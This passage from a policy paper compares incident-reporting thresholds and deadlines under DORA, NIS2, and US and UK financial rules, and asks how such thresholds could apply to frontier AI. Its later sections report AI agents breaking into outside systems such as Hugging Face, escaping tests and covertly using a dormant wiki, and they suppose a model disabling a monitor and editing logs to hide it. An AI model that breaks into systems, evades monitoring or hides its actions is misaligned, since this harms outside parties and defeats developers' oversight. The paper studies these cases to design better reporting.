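where $C$ means that the incident affected a critical service, $I$ that it was such an intrusion, and $n$ is the number of thresholds in the table that it meets.

The intrusion rule exists because an intruder can sit inside a bank's network without stopping any service, and at first nobody may know what the intruder has taken. Counting clients and hours would miss this. The regulation's preamble therefore wants malicious access to critical systems always to count as major. (The article itself is clumsier. Read literally, an intrusion that has already done serious damage to data falls under the data-loss row and needs a second threshold, while one that merely might cause data losses needs nothing more. The preamble makes it fairly clear that nobody intended this.)

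Small incidents can also add up to a major one. If incidents with the same apparent root cause occur at least twice within six months, and together they satisfy the formula above, the firm must treat them as a single major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated minor failures can reveal a significant weakness in how a firm manages risk.

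### Numbers for some firms under NIS2

NIS2's general test sets no numerical thresholds. According to Article 23(3), as reproduced by Springlex (2022), an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation. It is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations. An organisation must therefore judge how severe the disruption is and how severe it might have become.

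The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 replaces much of this judgement with numerical thresholds for some digital businesses. It covers cloud and data centre companies, managed IT and security services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, and several kinds of company that keep internet addresses and digital signatures working. It doesn't cover power companies, hospitals or railways, which must still apply the general wording as adopted in their national laws.

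An incident is significant if it meets any one of the regulation's criteria, whereas DORA usually requires two. Some criteria apply to every business on the list, such as a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or a death that the incident has caused or could cause. Others depend on the type of business. For example, a cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever number is smaller, have limited availability for more than an hour.

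A few of the criteria have no numerical threshold. If someone compromises physical access to a data centre, the operator must report it even if no service has failed. An incident also counts as significant if an intruder has established access to a company's network in order to disrupt it later. The regulation excludes planned maintenance, which would otherwise regularly exceed the downtime limits.

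### Judgement in the US and UK

The US rule has two steps. First there must be a computer-security incident, which the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC define as an occurrence that does actual harm to an information system or the information in it. The cause need not be malicious. Such an incident becomes a notification incident if it has "materially disrupted or degraded" one of three things, or is reasonably likely to:

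- the bank's ability to carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cost the bank as a whole a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability

The agencies had first proposed to include incidents that "could" have these effects. Banks objected that almost any incident could have them, so the agencies changed the wording to "reasonably likely to", which excludes outcomes that are "merely possible, or within imagination". But they refused to exempt outages shorter than 48 hours, or incidents confined to marketing or personnel systems, because they thought it simpler to judge an incident by its effects than by the kind of system involved.

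The agencies offer seven examples instead of thresholds. One is a denial-of-service attack (flooding a website with traffic) that keeps customers out of their accounts for an extended period, "e.g., more than 4 hours". Another is a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers and staff, with no duration given. The agencies encourage a bank in doubt to contact its regulator, and they generally don't expect to take action against one that files a notice by mistake. This leniency makes a vague standard much more workable, because a bank is unlikely to be penalized for an unnecessary report.

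In March 2026, the UK chose thresholds based on judgement, although it could have copied DORA's numerical ones. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), a firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, a risk to the firm's or other firms' soundness, or a risk to market stability or confidence. The rules take effect on 18 March 2027. Of the 65 respondents who commented on the draft thresholds, about 57% agreed with them. Some critics wanted quantitative limits for consistency, while others wanted more room for judgement. The FCA rejected numerical limits as impracticable because limits that suited firms of vastly different sizes and types could become too complex.

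Numbers have returned in the guidance. As an example of what payment firms should report, the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) describes a cyber incident that lasts more than two hours and affects over 10% of a firm's users and transactions. These figures aren't binding, but a compliance officer looking for a rule of thumb could use them.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness, uses an indicator that DORA's criteria lack. According to the PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026), an incident has probably met the threshold if the firm has formally escalated it to senior management or the board. This uses the firm's own level of concern in place of a direct measure of severity, but it could also make firms slower to escalate incidents.

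### One outage under four rules

Suppose a bank installs a faulty software update, and 60,000 customers can't use online banking or make transfers for three hours. The bank loses no data, the incident affects only one country, and the total cost is €30,000. Whether the bank must report the incident depends partly on how many customers it has in total.

If 400,000 people use the service, the outage affected 15% of them, which exceeds DORA's 10% threshold. It also exceeded the two-hour threshold for downtime. Because payments are a critical service, meeting these two thresholds makes the incident major. The blocked payments would not have met the threshold for transactions. If the 60,000 customers normally make 15% of payments, spread evenly over 24 hours, three hours' worth is about 2% of the daily total. Had the bank restored the service after an hour and fifty minutes, it would have met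 only the client threshold and could have logged the incident without reporting it, unless press coverage or repeated complaints met another threshold.

Now suppose that 2 million people use the service. The same 60,000 are only 3% of them, and fewer than 100,000, so the incident meets only the downtime threshold so far. But some of the 60,000 people locked out will complain, and repeated complaints from different clients meet the reputation threshold, as would a newspaper article. Whether this larger bank must report therefore depends on reputation, one of the few criteria without a numerical threshold. The Commission tells firms to consider how visible the incident was, which leaves the bank some room to argue that it did not meet this criterion.

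| Rule | 60,000 of 400,000 customers | 60,000 of 2 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Major | Major if complaints, press coverage or something else supplies a second threshold |
| NIS2's figures for cloud providers | Significant: over 5% of users for more than an hour | Not significant |
| US 36-hour rule | Probably a notification incident | Probably not |
| UK rules from March 2027 | Probably reportable | Arguably reportable |

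The NIS2 row is for a hypothetical cloud provider with the same number of users, because banks report under DORA instead of NIS2. Under the US rule, the smaller bank's outage resembles the agencies' example of a failed upgrade, and 15% is plausibly a material portion of its customers. It would be hard to call 3% material.

For the UK row, the FCA's guidance treats a failed upgrade that disrupts a retail bank's mobile app as reportable. It also describes a payment firm that reports an incident because more than 50,000 users, though under a quarter of its total, can't receive income payments. By analogy, the larger bank might also have to report. *Cyber Risk* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns banks that operate in both the UK and the EU of the opposite mismatch, in which DORA's numbers can require a report where the UK's qualitative test does not.

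### What DORA's thresholds produced in 2025

Two criteria account for most of the 3,383 major incidents in the European Supervisory Authorities' figures for 2025: duration and downtime, and the number of clients, counterparties and transactions affected. This is partly a result of the rules, since a complete outage affects all of a service's clients, so it meets the client threshold immediately and becomes major once it lasts more than two hours. Only about 16% of incidents counted as major because of their effect on reputation.

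Firms classified 51% of these incidents as system failures, 27% as external events, 18% as payment-related and 10% as cybersecurity incidents, and could choose more than one category. DORA's special rule for intrusions can't explain many of the reports, because few incidents involved cybersecurity and about a third of the cyberattacks were denial-of-service attacks, which block a system without entering it.

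The incidents were also mostly small. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. About 32% affected no transactions and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000. Only 30 incidents that year affected more than a million transactions. Fewer than 18% had any effect on other financial firms. Firms reported no cost for almost 40% of incidents and a cost below €1,000 for around 10%, and they left the field blank for another 15%. Excluding the blanks, firms reported no cost or a cost below €1,000 for nearly 60% of incidents.

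The published figures are broken down by sector and not by size of firm, so they can't be used to separate serious incidents at small firms from minor ones at large firms. This makes it hard to judge whether the thresholds are too low. A firm files up to three reports on a major incident, which seems excessive for an event that cost nothing and affected a few hundred people, but those people may be most of a small firm's clients. Any service with fewer than 10,000 clients can exceed the 10% limit with fewer than 1,000 affected.

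The reported costs are even weaker evidence. Firms are supposed to count the working time of staff who handle an incident, so a reported cost of zero is hard to believe for a major incident that the firm had to investigate and write up. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some of the zeros are mistakes, and some firms had entered dates in the neighbouring field for money recovered.

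The data can't show whether these incidents stayed small because firms spotted them early and contained them. The authorities prefer that explanation, and it may be true. Most of DORA's thresholds measure disruption that has already happened, so by the time an outage qualifies it has usually lasted two hours or affected a tenth of the firm's clients. The authorities also counted only incidents with a final report, partly to leave out open cases that firms might later downgrade. The data therefore cover only finished incidents that still counted as major once the facts were known, so their small size can't be explained by firms reporting early and then averting the worst. Showing that containment worked would require comparing these incidents with similar ones where the response was slow.

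Similarly, the authorities suggest that the low share of cybersecurity incidents may reflect good safeguards, but undetected intrusions would also produce a low share.

The thresholds look low if the aim is to find incidents that hurt many people, but more reasonable if it is to learn how financial systems fail, because a software fault that inconveniences 500 people at one bank may later inconvenience 5 million at another. The 2025 data doesn't support the idea that DORA's numerical thresholds work as an early warning. The intrusion rule can provide one, since it applies before anyone knows the damage.

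Numerical thresholds haven't made reporting uniform either. The European Supervisory Authorities still see different practices across sectors and countries, and suspect that banks under-report payment-related incidents by failing to tick every box that applies. One firm that runs market data infrastructure applied the criteria in its own way for much of the year, which inflated the total for its whole sector. With thousands of reports, a supervisor can spot such a firm and correct for it.

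### What the units would be for frontier AI

DORA's units of measurement suit AI incidents poorly, as applying its criteria to the Hugging Face break-in shows, with OpenAI in the position of the reporting bank. None of OpenAI's clients lost service, no transactions failed, and there was no downtime. The incident did last longer than 24 hours, because DORA counts from the first trace in the logs and OpenAI noticed the models' conduct only about two months later. It also attracted press coverage, but only after OpenAI had disclosed it, so a duty to report based on that coverage would be of little use.

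Meeting two thresholds would normally be enough, but the incident still doesn't qualify because DORA first requires an effect on a critical service, and none of OpenAI's was affected. If Hugging Face had been a bank, it would have had a strong case to report under the intrusion rule. DORA measures what happens to the reporting firm, which makes sense for banks because their failures begin inside the bank. An AI agent may cause an incident for someone else without affecting its developer. A threshold for AI has to measure what the developer's model did to others or, in a laboratory, what it did that it was not supposed to be able to do.

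DORA's intrusion rule applies only to malicious access, and it's unclear whether an AI agent searching for the answers to a test is malicious in the legal sense. A rule for AI could avoid this question by covering any access that the system's owner had not authorised.

Counting affected users also works poorly. For a developer with 500 million users, DORA's 10% threshold would be 50 million people, while its threshold of 100,000 would be only 0.02% of users. Short glitches could exceed the lower threshold every week, but if one person built a biological weapon with a model's help, the incident would meet neither threshold.

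It isn't obvious what to count as one AI incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A public database of AI incidents, mostly drawn from news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described large numbers of conversations, and the estimated number of harms for that year was between 10,014 and 110,025. Because one entry can stand for a single death or for tens of thousands of conversations, a threshold of, say, 100 harmed people means little until someone defines what counts as one incident.

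Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a raw count of incidents conflates how readily people report, how widely they use the system, and how often it does harm per use. If a chatbot's users double, its harmful replies may double even if the model is no more dangerous. For consumer products, this suggests a threshold based on a rate, such as harmful replies per million conversations about self-harm. Outsiders mostly lack the data to calculate such a rate, but a developer could do it from its own records. A rate doesn't help when a single model escapes from a test environment, so the threshold for that kind of incident has to be based on something other than quantity.

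### Thresholds based on harm

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident and most of California's follow the oldest approach, requiring a report once the harm is severe enough. Few people dispute that deaths and wrecked infrastructure matter, so the burden of reporting is easy to justify, and the definition won't go out of date when developers change how they build models. The US banking agencies defended their own rule on similar grounds when they refused to exempt particular types of system.

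The main problem with a harm threshold is that whether a failure must be reported can depend on luck. An agent that breaks into a server and finds nothing of value reveals the same failure as one that breaks into a hospital's systems and shuts down the ventilators, but only the second incident is reportable. This matters less in banking, where harm is frequent and varies in severity, so even a threshold based on realised disruption yields thousands of reports a year. The frontier AI harms that worry regulators most are rare and possibly very large, so under a harm threshold regulators would learn nothing from reports about them until one had occurred.

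Harm also tends to occur in other companies' systems, where the developer may be unable to measure it. Mengesha and colleagues object that the AI Act's list of harms leaves out many that are serious by any common-sense reading.

A forward-looking test may not fix this for AI. The US rule covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the agencies chose that standard because they believed banks were well placed to judge the likelihood. Banks have decades of outages to draw on, but an AI developer has almost no record from which to estimate how likely a catastrophe was when its agent escaped its control. The gap between harm that is "reasonably likely" and harm that "could" occur is therefore small in banking but very large in AI. Under the first standard, developers could honestly conclude in nearly every case that they had nothing to report. Under the second, they would have to report a great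 deal of ordinary misbehaviour, and banks objected to "could" because of this kind of over-reporting.

### Thresholds based on the type of event

A regulator can instead list events that a firm must always report, whatever harm follows. Some finance and cybersecurity rules already work this way, such as DORA's rule on intrusions and NIS2's rule on physical access to data centres. For AI, the list might include an agent gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, a model copying itself to a computer outside the developer's control, or an outsider obtaining a model's weights.

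Such a test is attractive because it needs few measurements. A developer can usually tell on the day it discovers a break-in that its agent entered a system without permission, though establishing the damage may take months. A list also works without many past reports, because deciding to include an escape from a test environment requires no statistics.

A list of reportable incidents covers only what its drafters thought of. Someone drafting one in 2024 would probably not have included agents taking over an abandoned wiki to leave one another messages. The items also need careful wording, because an agent that ignores a website's request to keep bots out has arguably accessed it without authorisation, and agents could do that thousands of times a day. The financial rules deal with this through qualifiers. DORA covers an intrusion only if it succeeds and could lead to data loss, and NIS2's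 general intrusion rule covers one only if it could cause severe disruption. Each qualifier reduces trivial reports but brings back some of the judgement that the list was meant to avoid.

A developer might also avoid reporting an incident by describing it as something that isn't on the list. For example, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether its agents attacked RubyGems or merely used it, and the company has an interest in the answer.

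### Thresholds based on a failed safeguard

Under the third approach, a developer would have to report whenever a specified safeguard failed, regardless of what the model did to the outside world. The law or the developer's own safety plan would list the safeguards, such as the isolation of a test environment, the monitoring of agents, or the controls on who can copy a model's weights.

Financial rules sometimes treat an incident as severe because the firm had to go beyond its ordinary defences. One of the US agencies' seven examples of a reportable incident is an unrecoverable system failure that forces a bank to activate its disaster recovery plan, and the PRA treats escalation to the board as a sign that an incident is reportable.

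This criterion suits laboratory events better than any based on users or downtime. It makes a failure reportable before the model is released outside the company, and the developer can observe the failure without knowing anything about a victim. It also produces useful information. If three companies report failures of the same kind of test environment, the regulator knows what to tell other developers to check.

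A reporting threshold tied to the safeguards a developer names can put careful developers at a disadvantage. A developer that names 20 safeguards has 20 ways to trigger a report, while one that names two vague ones has hardly any. A regulator that lets developers choose which safeguards to name should therefore expect short lists. The regulator could write a common list itself, but it would then need to know a good deal about how each company runs its models.

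Layered defences also make the threshold hard to set, because developers use several safeguards in the expectation that each will sometimes fail. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand and a second filter catches it, the system has worked, and reporting every miss would overwhelm the regulator. The duty to report would have to apply when the last layer fails, or when a safeguard fails in a way its designers had ruled out. A safeguard can also fail silently, as OpenAI's monitoring did in the Hugging Face case, and no report can be due until someone notices the failure.

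### How the designs would treat the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 show roughly how much the choice matters. In the table, "event" means successful unauthorised access to an outside system, and "safeguard" means the containment or monitoring of agents.

| Incident | Harm | Type of event | Failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent at Hugging Face | Disputed | Reportable | Reportable: containment and monitoring both failed |
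| Claude at three outside organisations | Disputed | Reportable | Reportable if the test was meant to keep the model off the internet |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | Not reportable | Not reportable unless attempts count | Depends on what the agents were permitted to do |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Not reportable | Depends on whether taking over a dormant site is unauthorised access | Probably reportable if monitoring was meant to detect such use |

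A harm threshold would not clearly require reporting any of the four incidents. A list of reportable event types settles whether the two break-ins must be reported, but not the other two incidents. The safeguard test is the broadest, but for three of the four incidents its result depends on what the developer had promised to prevent. A regulator would need those promises in writing before the incident.

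No single design is good enough, but DORA shows a way to combine them. Its percentages and hours would be of little use for AI, but its structure would be useful. Certain events are reportable on their own, and anything else needs two lesser signs of severity. For frontier AI, successful unauthorised access to an outside system could replace the intrusion rule. The lesser signs might be a failed safeguard, conduct that went unnoticed for more than a day, a loss to someone outside the company, and escalation to the developer's senior management. Developers would then have to report a failed filter if nobody noticed it for a week, but not a filter failure alone. Serious harm of the kinds already in the AI Act would remain reportable on its own.

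Such a rule would still contain vague terms, and with so few incidents the first version would probably be wrong somewhere. Tolerating mistaken notices, as the US agencies do, would help, because a developer unsure whether its agent had permission could report and let the regulator decide.

DORA's rule on recurring incidents would be worth copying too. AI agents can repeat the same transgression many times, and each instance may look too minor to report. A monthly check for shared root causes would require the developer to assess them together. NIS2's version for digital businesses would be inadequate because it adds up recurring incidents only by the company's financial loss, and an agent that repeatedly escapes its test environment may cost its developer nothing.

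## Near misses and warning signs without harm

If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, it harms nobody, so a reporting threshold based on harm does not cover the attempt. Security law distinguishes four things that people often confuse when they discuss close calls. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit. A *threat* is a circumstance, event or action that could do damage, such as criminals searching for that weakness. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, thanks to a safeguard or luck. An *incident with realised harm* is an event that has caused damage.

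| | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The remote log-in software has an unpatched flaw | A test environment has a route to the internet that nobody knows about |
| Threat | Criminals are using that flaw to enter other banks | A model in that environment tends to look for ways around its restrictions |
| Near miss | An intruder tries the flaw and a filter blocks the attempt | An agent finds the route and tries to enter a stranger's server, but guesses the wrong password |
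| Incident with realised harm | An intruder gets in and copies customer records | The agent gets in and copies the stranger's files |

Threats are the hardest of these to apply to AI. A bank's attackers are mostly outsiders, whereas an AI developer trains the model that may carry out the attack. If a model repeatedly tests its restrictions, one engineer might call that a threat and another a product defect.

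Whether an event is a near miss also depends on which harms a rule covers. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, the company suffered an ordinary security incident, but the break-in was arguably a near miss with respect to the four harms in the AI Act.

### Voluntary notices under DORA and NIS2

DORA has no category for near misses. Its closest equivalent is the *significant cyber threat*, which Springlex's *Article 19 Reporting of major ICT-related incidents* defines as a threat whose technical characteristics indicate that it could result in a major incident. Firms must record these threats internally and, where applicable, tell clients who might be affected how to protect themselves. Reporting them to the supervisor is optional. If a large bank under the ECB's direct supervision reports one, the national authority must pass the notice to the ECB immediately.

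*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) lists what a voluntary notice of a threat contains. The firm must describe the threat and say when it was detected, what the firm did to stop it and whom else the firm has told. It must also say which criteria for a major incident the threat would have met if it had materialised. The European Commission wanted to require less information than in an incident report, so that it wouldn't burden the firms that volunteer these notices.

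The form seems designed for attacks. Its questions cover changes in "threat activity" and indicators of compromise, the traces an intruder leaves behind. A faulty update that staff catch an hour before release would fit the form badly, even though system failures account for about half of the major incidents that firms report.

NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was "successfully prevented from materialising" or simply did not materialise. The definition therefore includes events avoided by luck as well as those stopped by defences. Any organisation may report a near miss voluntarily, including organisations outside NIS2's scope. The authorities may deal with compulsory reports first, and a voluntary report must not impose additional obligations on the sender. Every three months, each member state sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,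 anonymised totals that include near misses.

Few firms seem to use DORA's voluntary channel for reporting significant cyber threats. According to AFM's *DORA-update 7* (2026), the Dutch financial markets authority received 123 DORA notifications in 2025, of which 65 concerned major incidents, 54 concerned new contracts with technology suppliers, and only four concerned significant cyber threats. One would expect threats to be much more common than serious failures. The AFM thought the number of incident reports was too low as well, so some of the shortage may come from firms that were still learning the rules. These figures also cover only one authority in one year, and the yearly statistics from the European Supervisory Authorities don't show whether supervisors elsewhere received more threat notices. Still, the Dutch figures give little support to the hope that AI developers will report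 near misses voluntarily.

### How the US agencies narrowed their proposal

In January 2021 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed a rule that would have made some near misses reportable. They took its definition of a computer-security incident from the National Institute of Standards and Technology because they wanted terms that banks already knew. By November they had narrowed the definition considerably.

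| | Proposal, January 2021 | Final rule, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the computer system or its data | Actual or potential | Actual |
| Violations of the firm's security policies | Included, along with imminent threats of a violation | Left out |
| Disruption of the bank's business | "Could" happen | Has happened or is "reasonably likely to" |
| The bank's own judgement | It believes in good faith that the incident qualifies | It determines that the incident qualifies |

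Most commenters found the proposal too broad, with good reason. Banks face attempted attacks every day. Each malicious email that a filter catches carries potential harm, so a cautious compliance officer would report many of them, and a regulator would have to find the few important notices among them. One commenter, writing about notices from banks' service providers, wanted time for investigation so that false positives would not obscure material incidents.

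The burden also went beyond writing notices. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC estimated that a notification would take up to three hours of work, or $600 at a generous $200 an hour. With about 150 notification incidents a year, the whole industry would spend roughly $90,000, which is trivial. But this estimate covers only the incidents that banks report. Under a "potential harm" standard, a bank would also have to track and assess every event that might qualify, including those it decided not to report, and the people best able to do this are often the ones responding to the attack.

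Commenters added that banks can remedy many potential incidents effectively. If a regulator hears about a flaw after the bank has fixed it, there is nothing left to contain and nobody to help. One commenter argued that an incident should not count as significant if the bank had measures in place to offset its impact. Many also wanted to exclude violations of internal policy, since an employee who breaks a password rule is very unlikely to cause an incident that warrants prompt notice.

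The agencies accepted most of this. In a footnote responding to one commenter, they said a near miss counts only to the extent that it does actual harm to an information system or the information in it. Only one commenter had opposed requiring actual harm, and wanted the rule to cover serious harm even if it was not imminent.

Some commenters wanted banks to report only incidents that had already disrupted their business, but the agencies refused because they saw substantial benefit in hearing about likely disruption too. If malware has damaged a server and poses an imminent threat to a core business line, the bank must report it even if no customer has noticed. The final rule therefore covers near misses for the bank's business, but only when its computers have actually been harmed.

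How well the banks' reasons apply to AI depends on the purpose of the reports. The US rule exists mainly for warning and response, and an event that the bank has already dealt with is nearly useless for those purposes. Such an event may be ideal for learning, because the bank knows the cause and the fix and is no longer handling a crisis. The US agencies also had other sources of information, since the rule did not change banks' ordinary contacts with supervisors and the agencies encouraged banks to keep reporting lesser events that way. They did not create the separate voluntary channel that one commenter had suggested.

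### Why AI might need the opposite choice

One argument for compulsory near-miss reports in AI is that the worst harms may not be preceded by smaller ones. In banking, small failures are common and resemble the large ones, so a supervisor can learn a good deal about long outages by studying a hundred short ones. But if a new AI model is the first that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the first successful misuse could kill many people.

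Nobody knows whether severe AI harm will come without smaller events first, and what happened in 2026 is partly evidence that it won't. Within a few months, agents broke into several organisations and did little apparent damage, which looks like a run of such smaller events. But the harm-based definitions did not clearly cover those break-ins. The argument for near-miss reporting therefore still holds even if severe harm does come with warnings, because under the present definitions developers can often keep the warnings to themselves.

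The next step concerns the number of developers. Fischer and Presta name six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they committed to layers of controls and audits. Leaving out Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, gives five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the 2025 rates for European financial firms, first for all firms and then for banks, these five would file

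$$5 \times 0.18 = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 5 \times 0.57 = 2.85$$

reports a year, or about one and about three. The US figures give an even smaller number. The agencies' 150 incidents, spread over about 5,000 institutions, come to 0.03 each, so five developers would file one report every six or seven years.

| Borrowed rate | Reports per firm per year | Reports from five developers per year | Chance of a year with no reports |
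|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 86% |
| DORA, all firms | 0.18 | 0.9 | 41% |
| DORA, banks | 0.57 | 2.85 | 6% |

The last column assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, so the chance of a year with no reports is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of reports. With so few reports, a regulator would find it very hard to detect even a doubling of the rate. At 0.9 reports a year, it has a 77% chance of receiving at most one report. If the underlying rate doubled, that chance would still be 46%.

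This is an illustration, not a forecast. The European Supervisory Authorities warn that the number of incidents does not by itself indicate risk. Their rate for banks partly reflects groups of small banks that share suppliers. One failure at a shared supplier can generate dozens of reports, so the rate overstates how often separate failures occur. The real rate for AI may be far higher, but even at ten times DORA's average, the five developers together would file only nine reports a year.

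Early warning signs tend to appear in testing and internal use, where outsiders can't see them. The Hugging Face break-in, Claude's intrusions and Gemini's hacks of three companies all happened during tests. Those cases had victims who might have noticed, but an agent that tries to escape and fails may leave no trace outside the laboratory. Thousands of customers know about a bank's outage even if the bank doesn't report it, whereas outsiders are unlikely to learn of a failed escape unless the developer discloses it.

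Together, these claims make a strong case that an AI regulator will learn too little from reports of realised harm. They don't quite show that it would learn more from near-miss reports. That would be true only if near misses share causes with the disasters they are supposed to predict. This is plausible for an agent that escapes a badly isolated test environment, because a more dangerous model could use the same gap, but less plausible for a chatbot that gives one alarming answer in a million.

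### Counting near misses, and the cost of reporting them

Aviation can define a near miss by the distance between two aircraft, but AI has no comparable measure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says the field has yet to settle where the line falls between a near miss and a realised incident, and whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. Existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. The public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred. The paper adds that other high-risk industries systematically track near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

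Near misses are hard to count. Suppose an agent tries 400 passwords on a stranger's server and none of them works. A developer could count this as one near miss or as 400. It could also count none if the server accepts only a physical key, since no password would have worked. A regulator can choose a unit without waiting for the field to agree on one. Requiring one report per root cause, regardless of the number of attempts, would follow DORA's practice of grouping recurrent failures. But developers often won't know the root cause when they first have to decide whether to report.

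A flood of trivial reports is a greater danger in AI than in banking, because AI developers look for bad behaviour and have automated much of the search. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that check a model's inputs and outputs as they occur, slower programs that examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs that periodically go through the logs. People then have to check the alerts. If every alert counted as a near miss, staff at the developer and the regulator would spend their days writing and reading reports.

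With so few developers, though, a regulator can handle more reports from each. If five companies each filed one near miss every working day, the total would be about 1,250 a year, well below the 3,383 major incidents that European financial supervisors handled in 2025, although many authorities shared that work. One competent office could read five reports a day but not five hundred. Near-miss reporting therefore needs some threshold, but it can be much lower than a banking regulator would set.

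The most serious objection is that compulsory reporting could reduce testing. A developer that tests its models hard will find more alarming behaviour than one that barely tests them. If it has to report every finding and answer a regulator's questions about each one, careful testing will bring it more scrutiny. It might respond by running fewer tests, choosing gentler ones or training staff to describe results vaguely. Near-miss counts would also mislead anyone who used them to compare companies, since they partly measure how well each company monitors its models. Monitoring varies a good deal in what it catches. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

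A duty to test would limit this effect. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest models to assess systemic risks, so they cannot lawfully stop looking for them altogether. But a regulator will struggle to prove that a test nobody ran would have found something. It seems better to require reports of what a test was meant to prevent, but not of what it was meant to reveal. If a developer asks a model to attack a simulated network and it succeeds, the test has worked as intended and the result needs no incident report. If the model starts attacking a real network, the test has failed and the developer would report it, even if the attack achieves nothing. Developers could then test as harshly as they liked inside the simulated environment, and would report only when a model left it, or tried to, in a way they had not planned for.

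### California's deception clause

California's SB 53 already requires developers to report when a model deceives them, even if no harm results, and the clause's wording partly addresses each of the objections. It defines the event by what the model did, so nobody has to estimate how close the model came to hurting someone. It excludes trivial lies by covering only deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and it exempts tests, so researchers can provoke deception without having to report it each time they succeed.

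The exception is also narrow, because it covers only tests designed to elicit this behaviour. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its programming skill, the exception doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. California therefore avoids much of the EU's difficulty over whether a research exemption puts internal testing outside the law altogether.

As a near-miss rule, however, the clause covers very little. It applies only to deception, and a model can escape, break into a server or copy itself without deceiving anyone. This limit benefits careless developers, because a model can do these things without deception when monitoring isn't working. The developer must also discover the deception before reporting it, so successful deception goes unreported.

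The condition about catastrophic risk causes a further problem. Suppose a model doing routine programming work inside the company disables a monitor and edits the log to hide it. The legislators presumably had something close to this in mind. But the developer could argue that the monitor protected only a billing system, and that the episode did not materially raise the chance of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. With so few past cases to compare, the claim would be hard to disprove. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout has clearly met California's definition, which is unsurprising given how many conditions the rule has.

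A more useful version would keep the exception for tests but replace the estimate of catastrophic risk with a description of the safeguard involved. Developers would report whenever a model disabled, evaded or deceived a control they relied on to contain it, except during a test of that control. This would cover the edited log and the Hugging Face agent, and would require only facts that developers can establish.

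### Events that nobody has thought of

Any such list will miss whatever its drafters didn't imagine. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, starts from this problem. Some risks are known in outline, such as how a model will behave once a hospital relies on it, but a list can't include an ability that nobody expected a model to have. The paper's template is the reporting of harmful drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can reveal risks that the agency never specified beforehand. The FDA's systems have picked up device malfunctions and confusing labels as well as side effects.

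Gailmard and colleagues want to catch the unexpected, but they would start compulsory reporting with narrow criteria. They reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems and concluded that broad criteria either overwhelm agencies with low-priority reports or discourage people from reporting. At first, developers would have to report only narrowly defined, severe events, including security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". Users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily, and the regulator would widen the compulsory list as it learned. Even this narrow list would cover the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not the break-in did serious harm, because it includes security breaches.

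This design would have to rely on voluntary reports for most events of an unknown kind. Voluntary reporting works for drugs because the question is broad (did something bad happen to the patient?) and huge numbers of patients and doctors can answer it. It could also work for AI products in public use, since outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki and published the evidence about RubyGems. It would be much less useful for events inside a laboratory, where only people who work for the company could report them, and the four threat notices in the Netherlands suggest that companies might volunteer few reports.

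One solution is to follow the FDA, which sorts drug reactions partly by whether they are *unexpected*, meaning that nobody has observed or documented them before. An AI regulator could likewise require a report when an event is new. The first time a model got past a safeguard in a way that the developer had not documented, the developer would file a full report, including an answer to DORA's question about which thresholds the event would have met had it gone further. Later cases of the same kind would go into a quarterly count, much like the totals that national authorities send to ENISA. Gailmard and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without knowing how much people use the system, so the count would also have to include the number of agent runs or hours.

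Developers would file few reports of this kind, and the reports would cover what a regulator is least likely to know already. Developers would still have to decide whether an event was new, and some would be tempted to report an awkward event under a familiar category. The quarterly counts would partly check this, because the regulator would have reason to ask what was in a category that suddenly doubled.

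## Deadlines and when the clock starts

A regulator must decide which incidents firms have to report and how soon. A deadline consists of a length and an event that starts the clock. The starting event can matter more than the length, though the length gets most of the attention. A firm that has 36 hours from when it decides that an incident is reportable may well report later than one that has 72 hours from the first alarm.

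### The financial deadlines compared

| Rule | First notice | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of sending the first notice | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident | Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it | Within one month of the second report |
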